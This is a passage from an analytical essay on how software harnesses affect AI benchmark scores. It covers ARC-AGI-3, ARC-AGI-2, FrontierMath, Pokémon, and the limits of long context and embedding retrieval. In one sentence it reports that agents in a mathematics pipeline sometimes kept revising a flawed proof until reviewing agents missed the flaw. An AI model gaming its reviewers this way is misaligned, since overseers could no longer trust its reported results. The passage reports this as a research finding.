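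The drop from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% with a little is harder to dismiss. When Astra can't reason privately, it may do its working in the reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do the same working in private and lose it after the move. If so, the 17.5% reflects where Astra did its reasoning more than the quality of that reasoning.

### Which harness is the fair one?

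According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, while the Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. The foundation now publishes and labels both results, but it considers the Standard result more relevant to AGI because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

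OpenAI objects that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and that its products keep this reasoning too. On this view, the Standard harness removes part of the model's working memory, so it measures how well the model performs without that memory rather than what the model can do alone.

The foundation's original reason for a minimal harness doesn't fully answer this. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that a future AGI won't need people to prepare it for each new task. That is a good reason to exclude a harness full of tips about the games, but the Adapter's two settings contain no tips.

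A better argument for the Standard harness is that a generally intelligent system should adapt to awkward conditions. According to the system prompt, the model's whole reply carries over to the next turn, so a capable model could learn to put everything it needs there. Astra did this fairly well, inventing a compact notation to record details such as the length of each moving part and the order in which to change them. Sol scored 7.8% under conditions that TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats as the same, so Astra's 62.7% is a big improvement.

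The comparison with people favours OpenAI. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next, but the Standard harness removes a model's memory of its own thoughts. The harness also gives the model written notes, while the testers had no scratch pad, as ARC Prize points out when it warns against comparing them with a version of Astra that could run code and build its own tools.

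This makes it hard to say which harness tests the more native ability. Keeping a model's own reasoning in its context window is about as native as a method can be. A notes file is normally a workaround, but the minimal harness depends on one. The Adapter isn't purely native either, since it also uses compaction.

Outsiders also can't inspect what the Adapter preserves. ARC Prize calls Astra's saved reasoning state "opaque". The Standard harness has the same problem to some extent, since a company could be running tools behind its API, the interface through which testers reach the model. Strictly speaking, the foundation tests a company's service, which includes the model's weights but may include other software too.

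OpenAI doesn't regard its two settings as final either. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows, instead of relying on compaction alone.

### Dividing 63 points

Suppose somebody wants a number for the harness's share. Four of Astra's scores are enough for a simple calculation:

| | Standard | Adapter | Gain from the Adapter |
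|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning effort | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Gain from effort | 27.5 | 1.9 | |

Going from the lowest score to 98.6% adds 63.4 points. If one switches on the Adapter first and then raises the effort, the Adapter adds 61.5 points and effort adds 1.9. In the opposite order, effort adds 27.5 and the Adapter adds 35.9. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each contribution over all the possible orders:

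$$\text{harness} = \frac{61.5 + 35.9}{2} = 48.7, \qquad \text{effort} = \frac{27.5 + 1.9}{2} = 14.7.$$

The two shares add up to 63.4, so the harness gets about 77% of the gain.

The 77% is less informative than it looks because it averages two very different figures. The Adapter's share is 57% when the two changes are counted in one order and 97% in the other. Weighting the orders equally is a sensible convention, but no measurement of Astra could show that it is the right one. The order matters because the changes interact. Extra reasoning helps a lot when the harness discards it after each move, but hardly at all when the harness already preserves what the model needs.

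Part of the interaction comes from the ceiling at 100%, because a system that starts at 96.7% can't gain 27.5 points. Maximum effort narrowed the gap between Astra's score and 100% by 42% on the Standard harness (from 64.8 points to 37.3) and by 58% on the Adapter (from 3.3 points to 1.4). By this measure, effort helped slightly more with the Adapter, but the Adapter's improvement was only about two points, with one run per setting, so the comparison is weak evidence.

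The split also depends on the starting point. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% without the harness and 98.0% with it. Starting from there, under the same method, the harness accounts for 58.2 points and effort for 22.9.

"The harness" also combines several changes. If the "none" setting turns private reasoning off, the Adapter had little reasoning to preserve in that row, yet the score rose by 61.5 points. Most of that gain would then have to come from compaction or from having more of the earlier game in view. Testing the Adapter's features one at a time would settle this.

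### Where the model's share comes from

Astra's weights are the same in all four scores, so the calculation gives the model no share of the credit, even though it contributed to every score. Similarly, if a student scores 60% in a physics exam without her glasses and 99% with them, the glasses explain the 39-point difference, but both scores depend on her knowledge of physics.

Estimating the model's share of the credit requires testing a second model with the same software. On the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 54.9 points. A full two-by-two comparison of models and software would also require Sol's score on the semi-private games with OpenAI's two settings, but OpenAI's 38.3% is for the public games.

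A rough guess is still useful. Call the missing score *x*. Going from Sol on the Standard harness to Astra at its best on the Adapter adds 92.1 points, and the model's Shapley share is

$$\frac{(62.7 - 7.8) + (99.9 - x)}{2}.$$

If *x* were 38.3, as on the public games, the model would get about 58 points and the harness 34. If the two settings multiplied Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public one, *x* would be about 22.5, and the model would get 66 points and the harness 26. Either way, the model gets roughly two-thirds of the credit. This is consistent with the previous calculation, in which the harness got three-quarters, because that calculation compared Astra with itself and this one compares it with Sol.

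Without these comparisons, the Shapley value is useless for working out how much of the 99.9% belongs to Astra outright. A model that can't see the board or send a move scores nothing, and neither does an ordinary harness with no model, so the Shapley value gives each of them half of the final score, whatever that score is.

A harness can get a high score without a model contributing anything. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had recorded.

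Human preparation can also get into the weights, so a native gain can still be narrow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games was public, and may have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, against about 20% for Anthropic's earlier Fable-class models, but only tied with Fable 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. This difference is weak evidence of such training, and it doesn't show that Anthropic used the actual test games. But training a model on thousands of similar games and writing a harness full of advice about them are similar ways of preparing for a test, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper aims to discount both.

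### Opus 5 at 99.95%

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a much larger effect from software. It says a harness built by the developers of Strands Agents, a kit for building AI agents, raised Opus 5's score to 99.95%, and compares this with the model's verified 30.16%.

The harness stores the current board and a log of the game in files. Opus 5 can search the log, write and run programs, and save a list of moves for the harness to play. It wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. The published code creates a new agent each time it needs more moves, so Opus 5 has to get most of its information about the game so far from the files.

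The number 25 matches the size of the public set, while the 30.16% score is for the 55 semi-private games. It is therefore wrong to subtract one score from the other and call the 70-point gap a "harness effect". There is no agreed way to correct for the difference between the two sets of games. The foundation's March paper says the public games are easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy says they are harder.

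The foundation keeps scores on public games off its official leaderboard because it can't tell whether a system's designers used those games while building it. Strands describes its harness as the same minimal one that developers use in their products. The harness may be general, but the program that ran it for this test handles ARC-AGI-3's boards and action codes, and its tools come from PRO-LONG, an earlier harness that the foundation also used with Astra. Chollet's rule against knowledge of the format might well exclude this setup. The result also comes from a vendor's report on its own product.

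The claim of a large improvement is still believable. When Opus 5 came out, all the models in official testing had together solved only six of the 25 public games. Strands says Opus 5 finished every level of all 25, and Nvidia reports the same result with another harness. Unless both results are badly mistaken, software that lets Opus 5 write programs and search its history makes a very large difference on the public games. The results don't show how large the difference would be on games the harness designers hadn't seen.

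### Crossing models with harnesses

To find out how much a harness adds in general, researchers would need to run several models with each of several harnesses on the same games. The 2026 work on these games covers some of these combinations. *Schema* (2026) explains that the foundation doesn't release the non-public sets of games for general academic use, so academic researchers mostly have to use the public set.

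In *Continual Harness*, Karten tests his own harness against one called Hermes, using the same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for both. Each harness gets one attempt at each of the 25 public games, with matching interfaces. Karten's harness attaches a confidence rating to each memory, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule that play has repeatedly confirmed, so that a hallucinated rule is less likely to dominate later decisions. Keeping the model fixed makes this a clean comparison of the harnesses, but the result may not hold for other models.

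Agno, another vendor of agent software, varied the notes. A small Gemini Flash model scored 37.33 on the public games by itself and 96.42 with notes written by GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 scored 100 with notes from its own earlier play. If the notes describe the games being scored, the credit for exploring those games belongs to GPT-5.6, and Flash did not have to learn on first contact, the ability the games are supposed to measure.

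*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) gives the widest comparison, a table of eight systems compiled from different developers' results. Its most useful case is the Prime Agent harness, whose developers report a score of 95.5 with Opus 5 on the public games. Banwait adapted the harness for the foundation's competition, which uses hidden games. Entrants may use only openly available models on a single graphics processor, without internet access, and have nine hours for the whole set. The adapted system scored between 0 and 0.27 in the competition. It restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without solving one.

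The model, the games, the hardware and the harness all changed, so nobody can say which caused the collapse. But a harness's score clearly doesn't transfer from one model to another. According to Banwait, the Duck, which won the competition's first interim prize by having a small open model write and run Python, scored only 1.21 on the hidden games.

Banwait then wrote code that turns each grid into a list of objects and the relations between them, with guesses about what each object does. His new system scored 16.53. He concludes that models mainly fail at seeing the board and can plan well enough once they see it. In his own small test, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 moves on an opening level without finishing when it received the grid as raw numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 moves with a picture, and in 6 when it also had a description of the board and could write code. The human baseline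 is about ten moves, so the same model would score zero, 17% to 69%, or the maximum, depending on the harness.

He ran this test once, on one level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes the opposite, that perception isn't the limit, because a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game using the ordinary number format. With the harness, the model still scored 0% on another game. Strands also used no screenshots. These findings may be compatible, because whether perception is the bottleneck may also depend on the harness. A model without tools has to read 4,096 numbers to find the objects in a grid, while a model that can write code can have a program find them.

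### What a milestone claim should report

OpenAI's launch table is easy to misread. It lists 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, and OpenAI notes in a footnote that Astra ran with different settings. TNW admits that its early coverage repeated the comparison with Sol without mentioning the harness. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

A claim needs to include the model, the reasoning effort and the set of games. TNW says that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, while the published post gave 99.99%. The foundation's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so most of the discrepancy could come from quoting different rows. OpenAI's policy of reporting the best score at any effort also slightly favours lucky runs, so the number of attempts is worth stating too.

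Besides the harness's name, readers need to know what it keeps between steps, which tools it offers, whether its builders had seen the tasks or similar ones, and who ran the test. Comparisons with humans should also specify the harness. For example, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the Adapter.

A claim about a score should include the cost, because a harness can raise the score at greater expense. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Each of Astra's twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's current testing policy, so few outsiders could afford to repeat them.

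The most useful additions would be the same model's score on a minimal harness and the previous model's score on the new harness. The first shows how the ability changes when the software changes, and the second shows whether the new model was necessary. Astra's score on a minimal harness is 62.7%. The second comparison would need Sol's score on the semi-private games with its reasoning retained and compaction on, which was also missing from the calculation of the model's share.

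## Results first reached by human-designed pipelines and later by models

Engineers sometimes build a pipeline to get a result that no model can reach on its own, and some months later a new model reaches it with less help. Results on puzzles, research mathematics and Pokémon games all seem to fit this pattern. If the pattern is common, forecasters could treat today's pipelines as an early sign of later models' native abilities.

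### Twenty-nine guesses and three judges

In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. The independent researcher Johan Land built a system for these puzzles out of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes how it produces up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, some by reading the grid as text, some by looking at a picture of it, and some by writing a program. If the early candidates agree, the system stops. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the candidates' reasoning and pick two answers, and the two grids with the most support become the guesses.

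The system scored 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle, while the best single model at the time scored 54.2%. Its judges can choose an answer other than the most common one. On one puzzle, they picked the only correct candidate, even though twelve others agreed on one wrong answer and eight agreed on another.

ARC Prize announced this result on 3 February 2026. Days later, Google reported a score of 84.6% for *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, also verified by ARC Prize. Deep Think is itself more than one pass through a model. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, said that the December version explored several hypotheses in parallel and scored 45.1% with code execution. If the February version works similarly, part of what Land did has moved from the customer's software to Google's, but not necessarily into the model's weights.

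ARC Prize (2025) had predicted that general improvements from such systems would move "behind the API". Poetiq, a company that builds them, had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% at nearly forty times the cost.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a better example of a model catching up. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists it at 68.8% at its maximum reasoning setting, four points below Land's system. The previous version, Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%.

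The publication dates also understate Land's lead over Deep Think. He submitted his system on 15 December, 50 days before the announcement, so the lead was about two months. Google can't have learned much from a result published days before its own. Land noted that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and he expected it to keep narrowing.

Training on similar puzzles may explain some of the models' gains. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the correct ARC colours even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The puzzles were evidently well represented in its training data, though ARC Prize couldn't tell how much this helped.

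### A research group made of agents

Tier 4 is the top level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems. One of its problem writers says in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the aim was to write problems a professional mathematician would work on or give to an advanced postdoc.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that organises models like a research group. A coordinator divides a project into workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can send other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. People also wrote rules that the agents can't bypass. A coding agent can't mark its work as finished until the tests pass and a reviewing agent accepts the code, and every reviewer has to approve a workstream's final report.

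In May 2026 the system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly runs on, had solved 19%. The organisation of the agents doesn't explain the whole difference. Some of the agents could call Deep Think, and the system had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, whereas Epoch AI's usual harness has one.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set since the earlier score, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Fixing a faulty answer key can raise a score without any improvement in the system. The corrections are unlikely to explain most of the 50-point difference, but measuring their effect would require running the older system on the corrected set.

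Astra's result doesn't show a model working without software either, since Epoch AI's usual harness lets a model run Python, for example. The research group, with its coordinators and compulsory reviews, seems to have become unnecessary. "Absorbed" is a loose word here, because Astra comes from OpenAI and the pipeline from Google. Astra reached a result that the pipeline had been approaching, which would be true even if OpenAI had never heard of the pipeline.

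### From a map to the screen

A Pokémon game takes a person tens of hours, so it is a good test of whether a model can keep track of a long task. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025 using a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent engineer. The harness read the game's memory and described the surroundings in text, because the model had trouble using the picture. It also kept a map of explored areas and included helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. These helpers were copies of Gemini with their own instructions, so the model could already do this reasoning when a person set it up as a separate task.

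Later runs gave the model only the screen, so it had to see the walls, remember the layout and plan the route without the help Zhang's software had provided. This is the clearest of the three cases because we can list the help that was removed. But software still had to take the screenshots, press the buttons and manage a history too long for the context window. Pokémon is also a poor test of learning something new, since the web has many guides to the games.

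### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton gives the general argument for expecting such results, which is that methods relying on more computation overtake programs built on human knowledge. He bases this on the history of several fields. In chess, programs that searched very deeply beat programs built around human ideas of strategy, and something similar happened later in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-made detectors for edges and shapes.

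Land's failed experiments fit this well. He tried telling the models to identify the objects, then describe the transformation, then apply it, and he tried suggesting that they look for symmetry or rotation. The more prescriptive the prompt, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. He suspects that the models put their effort into following the instructions, and that the instructions pushed all the candidates towards the same answer.

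However, the successful part of his system generates many answers and chooses among them, which is search. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. His lesson therefore implies that hand-written advice will go out of date, but it gives little reason to expect the same of software that organises a search. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but it still relied on a search program that people had written.

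### Training the model to tidy its own context

Developers can train a model to take over a job from its harness. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, for instance, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) let the model choose when to compact its context, whereas ordinary compaction may interrupt it in the middle of a calculation. The model can call a *branch* tool to start a subtask in a separate stretch of context and a *return* tool to finish it. The software then deletes the intermediate steps and keeps only the model's short report.

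They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to use these tools and tested it on finding answers in a collection of documents and on fixing software. The folding agent could hold about 32,000 tokens at once, a tenth as many as the long-context agent.

| Agent | Document search | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|
| Long context, no further training | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Long context, reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 57.4% |
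| Folding, no further training | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, training with added penalties | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the fully trained versions. Folding leads by eight points on document search (twelve questions out of 150) and is level on software, which is still a good result against a window ten times larger. The skill also carried over to longer work. The model had trained with at most ten branches but used about 33 on average when given fifty questions at once.

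The last two rows differ because rewarding success didn't teach the model to fold well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its main thread on document search grew from about 12,000 tokens to 22,000. Sun and colleagues therefore added penalties for doing bulky work in the main thread and for straying from a branch's subtask, and the main thread shrank to about 8,000 tokens. People still designed this behaviour, but through training instead of the harness.

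The resulting skill is native but has no effect without outside software. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents Context-Folding as the frontier of the scaffolding approach, and notes that the model stays frozen and anything lasting is stored outside the weights.

### Letting the model write the tools

A model can also build the missing software while it works. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the ARC-AGI-3 games and on NetHack, a dungeon game. The harness only logs every move and the resulting board, without summarising anything, and the model writes its own code to search the log.

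GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games as a coding agent without the log, and 41.2% with it. When it had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1%. A text-search tool raised this to 27.2% and Python to 38.3%, so the log helped little until the model could write programs to analyse it. Deleting the agent's own files after every call lowered the score by only half a point, because the model could write the programs again.

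An earlier harness, WorldModeler, has a prompt of about 600 lines, with instructions to build a simulator of each game and keep it up to date. PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines and has no such instructions. With PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 still wrote a simulator for a game with two blocks in a maze, used it to find routes of more than 50 moves, and got full marks in all five runs. Over all the games, WorldModeler scored 45.1% to PRO-LONG's 41.2%, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. Most of WorldModeler's instructions apparently covered things GPT-5.5 could already do. Both harnesses used that model, so this isn't an example of a later model absorbing a harness's methods.

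Astra went further when ARC Prize ran it in the same harness. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs for finding routes, then for combat, then for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Astra also scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with OpenAI's own context features, so it no longer needed the searchable log, at least on games of this length.

#### Is a harness that the model builds native?

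Writing the route-finder is a native ability because the idea and the code come from the weights, but running it is not, since a Python interpreter does the searching. ARC Prize takes much the same view, attributing results in this harness to the model and its tools together. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably give no credit either, because they switch off external tools.

That seems too strict for some purposes. The usual complaint about a pipeline is that people have to prepare it for each kind of task, and this doesn't apply if the model prepares it. A company that wants to give an assistant an unfamiliar job cares more about whether an engineer has to spend a month on it first than about whether the assistant then writes code to do it. A harness that the model builds should therefore count toward a milestone about doing new work without human preparation, but it shouldn't be enough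 on its own for a milestone about learning. In Fox and colleagues' tests, each ARC-AGI-3 game started with an empty workspace, so the model couldn't reuse anything it had built for an earlier game.

### Does the gap close or move?

People keep building new harnesses that outperform the models. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains.

| Date | Test | With less help | With the pipeline | Gap in points |
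|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 31% | Poetiq, 54% | 23 |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% | Land, 72.9% | 19 |
| May 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19% | AI co-mathematician, 48% | 29 |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.5, 24.0% | PRO-LONG, 41.2% | 17 |
| August 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Opus 5, 30% | Prime Agent, 95.5% | 66 |

The last gap is probably overstated, because the 30% appears to be for the semi-private games and the 95.5% is for the public ones. The tests and budgets also differ, so the table can't show whether the gap is growing, but it does show that harnesses still help even as models improve.

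This is a good objection to the view that scaffolding will disappear, but a much weaker one to the claim that models will take over a particular job that a harness does now. Engineers build harnesses where models fail and lose interest in a test once models pass it, so there would always be a gap somewhere, even if models eventually took over every function that any harness had performed. Someone forecasting one ability needs to know what happened to the harnesses for that ability, and the overall gap is little help with that.

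### The pipelines nobody remembers

All three pairs of results are here because a model later matched the pipeline. People rarely write about a pipeline that was useful in 2024 and still is, and most pipelines that failed never became public. Land is unusual in listing his failures. One system gave the solver a hint from an earlier pass, and another split the work into stages with handoffs between them. Both made results worse, so a later model had nothing to match. Sutton's essay has the same selection problem, since he chose fields in which his lesson had already proved true.

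A fair count of how often models catch up with pipelines would start with every pipeline that held a record on some date and follow all of them forward. Even if models caught up with most of them, that wouldn't show that pipelines are early signs of what models will do. Models have been improving at almost everything, so they will eventually pass most scores, however those scores were first reached. A pipeline is an early sign only if models learn to do what it can do sooner than equally hard things it can't.

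Land's data would allow a rough test of this. His system solved 128 of 167 test grids on the public puzzles, and he has released the full record of the run. One could take the grids that single models usually failed, divide them into those the pipeline solved and those it didn't, and see whether the next generation of models does better on the first group. A difference wouldn't be conclusive, because the puzzles have been public long enough that later models might have trained on them, and the grids the pipeline failed may simply be harder. But finding no difference would count against the idea that pipelines foreshadow models.

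### Jobs that models have not taken over

Models seem to replace the parts of a pipeline that make up for weak reasoning, such as advice on how to approach a puzzle. They have made much less progress in replacing parts that supply something a model with fixed weights can't produce, however well it reasons.

Fox and colleagues had agents play five games of NetHack in a row, with and without a log that carried over between games. The log made little difference in the first game. By the fifth, GPT-5.6's best progress score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and Kimi K3, an open model, showed a similar ratio. All five games used the same seed, the number that generates the dungeon, so the log may have preserved the layout as well as lessons about how to play. Either way, the model couldn't have kept that information itself. The newer Astra's best published game reached 20.6% without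 the log or coding tools, while GPT-5.6's best five-game run with the log reached 40.8%. GPT-5.6 had many more attempts, so the comparison isn't fair, but it gives no sign that a better model makes the log unnecessary.

Checking is a harder case. ARC Prize expected the best accuracy on specialised tasks to keep coming from expert knowledge and checking programs outside the model. A stronger model needs less checking because it makes fewer mistakes and catches more of them. But a test suite shows what the code actually did, which a model can't learn by reasoning about the code. Checks that consist of another model's opinion don't have this advantage. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent with a flawed proof would occasionally keep revising it until the reviewing agents could no longer find the flaw. A better model could plausibly replace that kind of review, and Astra's FrontierMath score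 suggests that one largely has.

Other pipelines exist to provide a guarantee, like the code that enforces the 6% surcharge limit. A model that never got surcharges wrong would make that code redundant in practice, but the auditors would probably still want it.

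## What happens to long context, retrieval and notes as material grows

The log that helped GPT-5.6 at NetHack covered only five games. An assistant that works in an accounts department for three years will produce a far longer record. The harness can put that record in the context window, search it, or condense it into notes, but each of these gets harder as the record grows.

### Why long inputs cost more

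Models read by *attention*, a calculation in which each token draws on every token before it. In the standard design, reading *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, so ten times as much text takes a hundred times as many. The model saves intermediate results for each token to avoid repeating this work, but it has to go through all of them to write each new token. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026), which tested older models, attributes much of the slowdown on long inputs to chips spending more time moving these results than doing arithmetic.

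In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of long context on three open models. Allowing contexts of up to 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 made each output token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Customers often don't notice, because providers tend to quote the same price per token regardless of context length.

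### Why accuracy can fall before the window is full

Attention normally divides a fixed total weight among the tokens, so passages that resemble the right one can draw weight away from it. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which accuracy dropped when the surrounding text was related to the question. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes research that found models use material in the middle of a long input less reliably than material at either end.

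MRCR v2 tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. In its eight-needle version, a long conversation contains the same request eight times, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. Models have improved quickly. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a blog survey from March 2026, gives GPT-5.4 a score of 36.6% on conversations of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. OpenAI reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on the same range. OpenAI ran these last two tests itself and used the reasoning effort that scored best, but that can't account for a gain of about 60 points.

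MRCR v2 asks for one passage, though, and experience of a job is seldom in one passage. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, collected 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and measured how scattered the evidence for each answer was:

$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{\text{irrelevant tokens between the first and last piece of evidence}}{\text{all irrelevant tokens}}.$$

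A question about what one haulier charged last March has a dispersion of 0, because the answer is on a single invoice. Finding out whether hauliers' surcharges have gradually risen requires invoices from throughout the file, so the dispersion of that question is close to 1.

Qin and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. As the input got longer, scores fell sharply on questions with widely scattered evidence but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was in one place. The average effects were small. Within each task, scores were 1.1 percentage points lower at the upper quartile of dispersion than at the lower, compared with 1.7 points for length and 1.6 for the number of dependent reasoning steps. The models seem to struggle when the input is long and the evidence is also scattered. A clerk's sense of what a normal invoice looks like rests on evidence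 like this, because she got it from hundreds of invoices. Qin and colleagues didn't test Astra, so newer models may have narrowed this gap as well.

Long chains of inference are difficult for models even when the context window is far from full. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 stayed accurate on chains of up to 16 steps and then declined, while Claude Opus 4.7 was near chance by 22 steps. The inputs stayed well within both models' windows, but they grew along with the chains, so the test can't fully separate the effect of chain length from that of input length.

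Showing a model more text doesn't reliably help either. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested agents on questions about a scientific simulator, 37 of which involved long outputs. When the harness allowed five times as much raw output into the context window, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each answered two fewer of these 37 questions correctly, and GPT-5.1 answered three more. GPT-5.4's average input rose from 155,000 to 410,000 tokens per question.

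### Keeping the context short

Belcak and colleagues think most work doesn't need a long context. They compared a harness that keeps the whole history with one that compacts it at a fixed limit, between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Across six sets of multi-step tasks, the limits changed Claude Opus 4.5's scores by between -3.7 and +5.6 points and Sol's by between -3.3 and +4.4. The estimated cost fell to between a half and a ninth of what it was with the whole history. When they compacted after every action, Sol's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, fell only from 84.4% to 82.4%.

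These results are less relevant to a three-year job than they seem, because most of the tasks were short. The median SWE-bench run with its full history peaked at 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for Sol. In software, the code itself is also a record of the work, as Patel pointed out to Amodei. An accounts assistant can look at old invoices but has no similar record of what a clerk said on the telephone.

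For long documents, the harness put the text in files and let the model select which parts to read. Accuracy rose in nearly every test, by as much as 40 points for Opus 4.5. Some of that gain probably came from documents too long for Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window. But the total amount the model read hardly grew with the length of the document, which is good evidence that many questions about long documents can be answered from a small part of the text.

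### Searching by numbers

Reading selectively requires a way to find the right parts. Most retrieval systems use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a small model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness computes a list for every document in advance. It then computes one for each question as it arrives and returns the documents whose lists are most similar to it.

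Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that this method can't return every possible set of documents. Think of the question's numbers as a direction in space. To return a given set of *k* documents out of *n*, the question has to match all of them better than any of the others, by a margin of 2*γ* to allow for noise. Different sets need directions that are some distance apart, and a space with *d* dimensions has room for only so many:

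$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d.$$

With *γ* = 0.1, an embedding needs at least 52 numbers for a search to be able to return any set of 10 documents from a million, 425 for any set of 100, and 3,296 for any set of 1,000. Web search usually uses embeddings with fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

Few companies will ever need to retrieve every possible set of a thousand documents from a million, so the theorem alone isn't alarming. But embedding models also failed at a task that looks trivial. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short profiles of what people like and asked questions such as who likes Hawaiian pizza, each with two correct profiles. The leading models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results. Keyword search was almost perfect, but its score fell by 89% when the researchers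 replaced the items in a smaller set of profiles with synonyms, compared with 39% for one embedding model.

The number of dimensions can't be the main reason for this failure. Only 46 profiles were correct answers to any question, and Weller and colleagues could fit those into 12 dimensions by adjusting the numbers directly. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) checked this on 20 datasets by keeping each document's existing numbers and calculating how well the best possible question numbers would do. On nearly all the datasets, these would have found over 95% of the right documents. The models that turn questions into numbers mostly found less than half, even after extra training, because they hadn't learned to produce question numbers that would retrieve the rest.

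### When the question gives no hint

This weakness is severe when a question shares few words with the document needed to answer it. BRIGHT is a set of retrieval tests built around such questions. Wikum and colleagues trained a large embedding model on some of them, and it then found 98% of the right documents for those questions and 25% for new ones.

Suppose a haulier bills the accounts department for a delivery to Hull in March, and a memo from the facilities team says the Humber site will be shut that month. The memo makes the invoice suspicious, but the two documents have few words in common. A clerk who had read the memo might question the invoice without searching for anything, while the assistant would have to search for a reason to doubt an invoice that seems normal.

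Better search can help with part of this. One method gives each document many short lists of numbers, roughly one for each word or word piece, instead of one for the whole text. With training, it found 99.8% of the correct profiles for new questions on Weller and colleagues' likes test. Another method fetches more documents than necessary and has a strong model read them all, which works only if the memo is among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the 46 relevant profiles at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

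The model can also search repeatedly, changing its query as it learns more. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on very long documents, the best such system beat Claude Opus 4.6 reading the text in one go. Other search systems did worse than a single reading when they missed a necessary page or brought in distracting ones.

### Old entries that used to be right

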